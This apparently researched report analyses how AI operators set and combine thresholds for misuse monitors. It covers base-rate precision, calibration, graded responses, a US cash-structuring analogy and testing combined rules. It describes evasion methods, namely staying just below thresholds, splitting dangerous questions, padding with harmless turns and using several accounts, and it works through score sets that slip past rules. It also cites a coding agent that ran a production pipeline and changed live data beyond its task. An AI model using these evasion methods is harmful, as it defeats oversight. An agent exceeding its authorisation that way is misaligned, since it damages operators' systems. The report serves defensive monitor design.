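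Anthropic's classifiers allowed some of this work by design, because the same research can lead to a medicine or a poison. Anthropic concludes that it also needs information about accounts and institutions, and that it should offer the most advanced biology capabilities only to trusted users. A trusted-user programme could also help the toxicologist in the earlier example, but it might exclude legitimate researchers without a recognised institution.

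Zero data retention also has legitimate uses, such as protecting the privacy of a hospital's patients. An operator could delete the text and keep only the number of flags, but then reviewers couldn't tell a novelist from an attacker, and no monitor could analyze the messages together. Even the count can be sensitive, because repeated self-harm flags reveal something about a person's health. A buffer like Brown and colleagues' is more intrusive, because it stores the messages a user may least want anyone to read.

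Companies also have to decide whom to tell about a flagged user. According to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, a summary of news coverage from August 2025, OpenAI said that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A company can therefore use a user's history to offer help without sharing it with the authorities.

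## How should a combined threshold be set when people will adapt to it?

The threshold should depend on what the system does to the content it flags. Because harm is rare, even an accurate rule flags mostly harmless people, so a flag usually justifies a closer look but seldom a block. The operator should also assume that some users will learn to stay below the threshold, and should estimate how much harm they can still do.

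### Precision when harm is rare

Corll's peak-plus-accumulation rule detected 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.20% of harmless conversations. Of its 655 flags, 534 were correct, a precision of 81.5%. But attacks made up 5.5% of the test conversations, which is probably a far higher share than on most services.

Suppose instead that one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. A million conversations then include 100 attacks, and the rule catches about 91 of them. It also flags 1.20% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or about 12,020. Precision falls to 91 out of 12,111, or 0.75%.

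A flag, like a score, has a likelihood ratio. For this rule the ratio is 90.8% ÷ 1.20%, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by about 76. In the test data, that raised the odds from 1 in 17 to more than 4 to 1. If only one case in 10,000 is an attack, a flag raises the odds to only about 1 to 132.

At that base rate, a rule with the same detection rate could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless conversations if half its flags were to be correct. To be 95% confident that the rule met this standard, the operator would have to run it on about 33,000 harmless conversations and get no flags.

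Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, compares moderation models by their expected cost per item:

cost = (share harmless × false-positive rate) + (share harmful × λ × miss rate)

Here λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. With 1% of content harmful and λ at 10, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected loss of six general-purpose models, at 0.15. It missed 54% of harmful content and flagged 10% of harmless content. Hu doesn't include the option of flagging nothing, which has an expected loss of 0.01 × 10, or 0.10. On these assumptions, the operator would do better to switch the moderator off than to let it block content. Blocking with OLMo is better than flagging nothing only if a miss is more than 21 times as bad as a false alarm.

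### Graded responses

The operator can make each false alarm less harmful by choosing a milder response. In this invented example, a harmful conversation does 1,000 units of damage, and any of the responses would prevent all of it. Each response is worth taking if it is expected to prevent more damage than it causes to harmless users.

| Response | Cost if the conversation is harmless | Worth taking if the chance of harm is above |
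|---|---|---|
| Closer reading by a stronger monitor | 1 | 0.1% |
| Narrower answer, without specific steps | 20 | 2% |
| Human review | 50 | 5% |
| Block | 300 | 23% |

At a precision of 0.75%, a flag from Corll's rule justifies only the closer reading. If the stronger monitor also flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless conversations that the rule flagged, about 82 attacks and 120 harmless conversations remain. The chance of harm is then about 40%, which is enough for a block, though an operator could easily have people read all 202 conversations first. This estimate assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, but role-play and fiction caused many of Corll's false alarms and may cause false alarms in a stronger monitor too.

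Human review of uncertain cases helps only if a monitor is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. Hu simulated sending reviewers the half of the items on which each model was least confident. The error rate on the remaining items fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but OLMo was still wrong on 25% of them.

Users also learn less about the threshold from milder responses. A blocked user learns that the last message went too far, but users can't see when a message has only triggered a closer reading.

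### Putting scores on one scale

Scores need a common scale before a system can add them. The six models in Hu's study averaged 94% confidence but were right only 74% of the time. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides a model's logit by a number fitted on labelled examples. The fitted number was 2.7 for OLMo and 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a raw score of 0.99 becomes about 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama.

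This correction changes no decisions for a single model with its threshold at 0.5, but it matters a lot in a sum because it gives Llama's logits less than a third of the weight of OLMo's. It can't correct a model that is biased toward one answer, and Llama flagged 85% of harmless items both before and after. An operator can also fit an offset, or replace each score with its p-value on harmless traffic.

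The score also needs correcting for the base rate. About half of Hu's test items were harmful, so a calibrated score of 0.85 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 5.5. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, the same evidence implies a 0.05% chance that an item is harmful.

Severity ratings from language models aren't directly comparable either. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models used written criteria to score 2,904 records of AI coding agents from 1 to 10. In one record, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. In another, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file, but that kind of token is public by design. The table shows some of the scores.

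| Scored by | Unauthorised production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With an alert threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would report both records and Sonnet 4.6 would report neither. Adjusting the scale could not separate the two records, because each model gave both the same score.

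Apollo Research picked these examples to show disagreement, and the models did better overall. Opus 4.8's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores and were off by about one point on average. A strong model's ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but a score of 7 can mean different things from different models. The size of the errors also varied by type of failure, so an operator should check calibration separately for each type.

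Averaging scores from different models improved calibration more than averaging repeated scores from one model, because repetition cancels random variation but not a model's tendency to score high or low. The errors of some Claude models correlated at up to 0.78, and those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at 0.76, so the best combinations used models from different companies. Language models also produced the reference scores. The researchers agreed with 99 of the 100 they checked by hand, but some of the measured accuracy may reflect tendencies that language models share.

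### Setting the threshold on the whole rule

An operator can't set a combined rule's false-positive rate by setting each part separately. If ten monitors each flag 1% of harmless content, a union rule could flag from 1% to 10%, depending on how much the flags overlap. The operator should fix the weights, run the complete rule on a fresh sample of harmless traffic, and then choose the threshold that gives the allowed false-positive rate. For a hybrid rule, the operator can count how many items in the sample are flagged by at least one of the two tests.

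Updating one monitor can change the error rates of the whole rule. In the ten-monitor example, suppose an update raises one monitor's scores on harmless content by one standard deviation. The total then flags 2.2% of harmless content instead of 1%, and the union rule flags 2.7%. An update that lowers the scores is harder to notice, because it causes missed harm instead of complaints. Before switching, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same traffic and compare the combined rule's decisions.

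Attackers adapt to the threshold and most other users don't, so a false-positive rate measured on past traffic is more likely to stay accurate than a detection rate measured on past attacks.

### The precedent of cash reporting

US banks have reported large cash transactions under a public threshold since 1972. They must file a report when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress. If the rule applied to each transaction separately, someone could avoid a report by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones.

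In 1986 Congress responded by making it a crime, called structuring, to split transactions to avoid reports. The law, U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies only to people who act "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add transactions together. Under the current rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank treats cash deposits made at any of its US branches on one business day as a single transaction if they total more than $10,000 and the bank knows they are by or for the same person. The same rule applies to withdrawals.

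Adding up transactions reduces how much money a person can move without exceeding the threshold, but doesn't eliminate it. A person who deposits $10,000 on each of about 250 business days puts $2.5 million a year into one bank without triggering this report. Banks must therefore also report patterns that look like attempts to avoid the report. They reported more than 900,000 structuring activities a year from 2019 to 2023. Many law-enforcement officials told GAO that the threshold leads criminals to behave in ways that other methods can detect.

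An AI company could likewise look for users whose scores repeatedly fall just below a threshold, or who reword a blocked request until it passes. But innocent people also reword blocked requests, and investigators enforcing cash-reporting rules have harmed innocent people by treating a pattern as proof.

*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury inspector general who oversees the tax service, examined structuring cases in which the government had seized money. The money was legal in 91% of 278 cases where its source could be determined. The owners included restaurants, jewellers and petrol stations. Investigators had usually relied on the pattern of deposits without first asking the owners about it. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations for keeping transactions at or below $10,000, and in most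 of these the auditors found no sign that anyone had checked the explanations.

The owners in the 91% weren't necessarily innocent, because structuring legal money is also a crime if the purpose is to avoid a report. Still, the government took $17.3 million in 231 cases where the money was legal and the auditors found no tax violation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017). In 2014 the tax service decided to pursue only illegally earned money unless the circumstances were exceptional, and it later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back.

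A cash report is a mild response because the bank still accepts the deposit. The damage came from seizing money because of a suspicious pattern alone. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it closed accounts only because their scores stayed just below a threshold.

Aggregation also requires collecting data on transactions well below the limit. One large bank told GAO that it records who makes each cash transaction of $500 or more. Some combined reports cover hundreds of people, and investigators said these reports can mix unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. AI companies face the same problem when they link accounts on weak evidence.

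The threshold has also become much stricter because nobody adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023, and that an adjusted threshold would have cut reports by at least 90% each year since 2014. Banks filed 20.5 million cash reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). Law-enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed over the preceding decade through the main government portal.

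The tax service still defends the current threshold. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that the median amounts in the cash reports the service used were between $12,000 and $12,543, so a much higher threshold would remove most of them. But that doesn't show that small transactions are especially suspicious, since most cash reports, used or not, may be just above the limit. GAO estimates that 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead of cash reports, though some would have worked less efficiently. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher thresholds and rules that consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

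### Limiting the total information released

It is easy to calculate how much cash fits below a threshold because cash comes in dollars. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a comparable unit for dangerous information. They measure how much a model's answers raise a person's confidence in the correct answer to a harmful question. If that confidence rises from b to a, then:

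leakage = a × log(a ÷ b)

With natural logarithms, a rise in confidence from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it counts as only 0.02 because the person still knows almost nothing. The measure depends on what the person ends up believing, so it doesn't matter whether the information came from one forbidden answer or thirty innocent ones.

Glukhov and colleagues tested attacks that split up multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. With one attacking model, splitting the biology questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for a conventional attempt to get past the safeguards. The filter also flagged the split version less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15.

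Their proposed defence limits the expected leakage over any k questions that a person might ask. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. That term is zero if, for example, the facts fully determine every answer. To keep each answer within ε, the system withholds answers at random and gives the real one with probability:

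t = ε ÷ (the most that any single answer could be expected to leak)

If this comes to more than 1, the system always answers.

Suppose the most revealing answer leaks 0.5 and the operator allows a total of 1 over 100 questions. Then ε is 0.01 and t is 2%, so the system withholds 98% of its answers. With a limit of ten questions, it would still withhold 80%. The model's usefulness falls by the same percentage.

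Random withholding is crude, but Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any system meeting the limit must restrict what some honest users can learn. A toxicologist and a poisoner may need the same fact, and a system that can't tell them apart has to withhold it from both. The loss is smaller for users whose questions have little to do with the harmful one.

To withhold answers only on sensitive questions, an operator would need a monitor to recognise them, and a decomposition attack uses questions that monitors fail to recognise. The limit also covers a fixed number of questions per person, so someone with ten unlinked accounts gets ten times the allowance. And the operator would have to estimate what attackers already know.

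A looser version may still be useful. The operator could estimate how much detail a user has received on a dangerous subject and give narrower answers as the total grows. This would put a rough limit on what one account can collect, though it wouldn't guarantee safety.

### Testing a combined rule

Before using a rule, an operator can check whether adding suspicious evidence ever lowers the combined score. Averaging fails this test because adding a score of 0.4 to two scores of 0.6 lowers the average to 0.53, even if 0.4 is well above what harmless content usually scores.

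Corll's rule can fail it too. Its escalation bonus of 0.2 applies only while the scores of the latest turns keep rising. Suppose seven harmless turns precede one that scores 0.3 and another, in a different category, that scores 0.4. The conversation's score is 0.85, and the software blocks the request. If another turn scores 0.3 in the same category as before, the bonus disappears and the conversation's score drops to 0.685, below the threshold of 0.7. If the software blocks only single requests and lets the conversation continue, the new request passes. Using the conversation's highest score so far would prevent this, but a false alarm would then count against the user for the rest of the conversation.

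The operator should also check how much harmless padding lowers the score, by inserting one, two, five and ten harmless turns between the suspicious turns of recorded attacks and measuring detection each time. Some reduction is necessary, or every long conversation would eventually trigger an alarm. But padding takes an attacker almost no effort. A separate count of suspicious turns over a fixed period would limit the effect of padding, because harmless turns can't lower the count.

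Finally, the operator should look for the most suspicious set of scores that would still pass. Under the union rule in the ten-monitor example, all ten scores can be 3.08, just below the threshold of 3.09. Their total is 30.8, although only 1% of harmless items total more than 7.36. The hybrid rule catches this case but can miss another. If five scores are 3.28 and the other five are −1.66, no single score reaches the threshold of 3.29, and the total of 8.1 stays below the threshold of 8.15. Counting negative scores as zero would raise the total to 16.4, far above any reasonable threshold, but the operator would then have to recalibrate the threshold.

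The worst case measured in scores may not be the worst in practice, since a decomposition attack can do serious damage while every score stays near zero. The operator therefore also needs testers who know the rule and try to do as much harm as possible without triggering it. They should report that harm in practical terms, such as how many people a fraud could reach in a day or how much of a dangerous procedure someone could obtain. Multiplying this by the number of days and accounts an attacker could use gives a rough estimate of how much harm the attacker could do without crossing the threshold.
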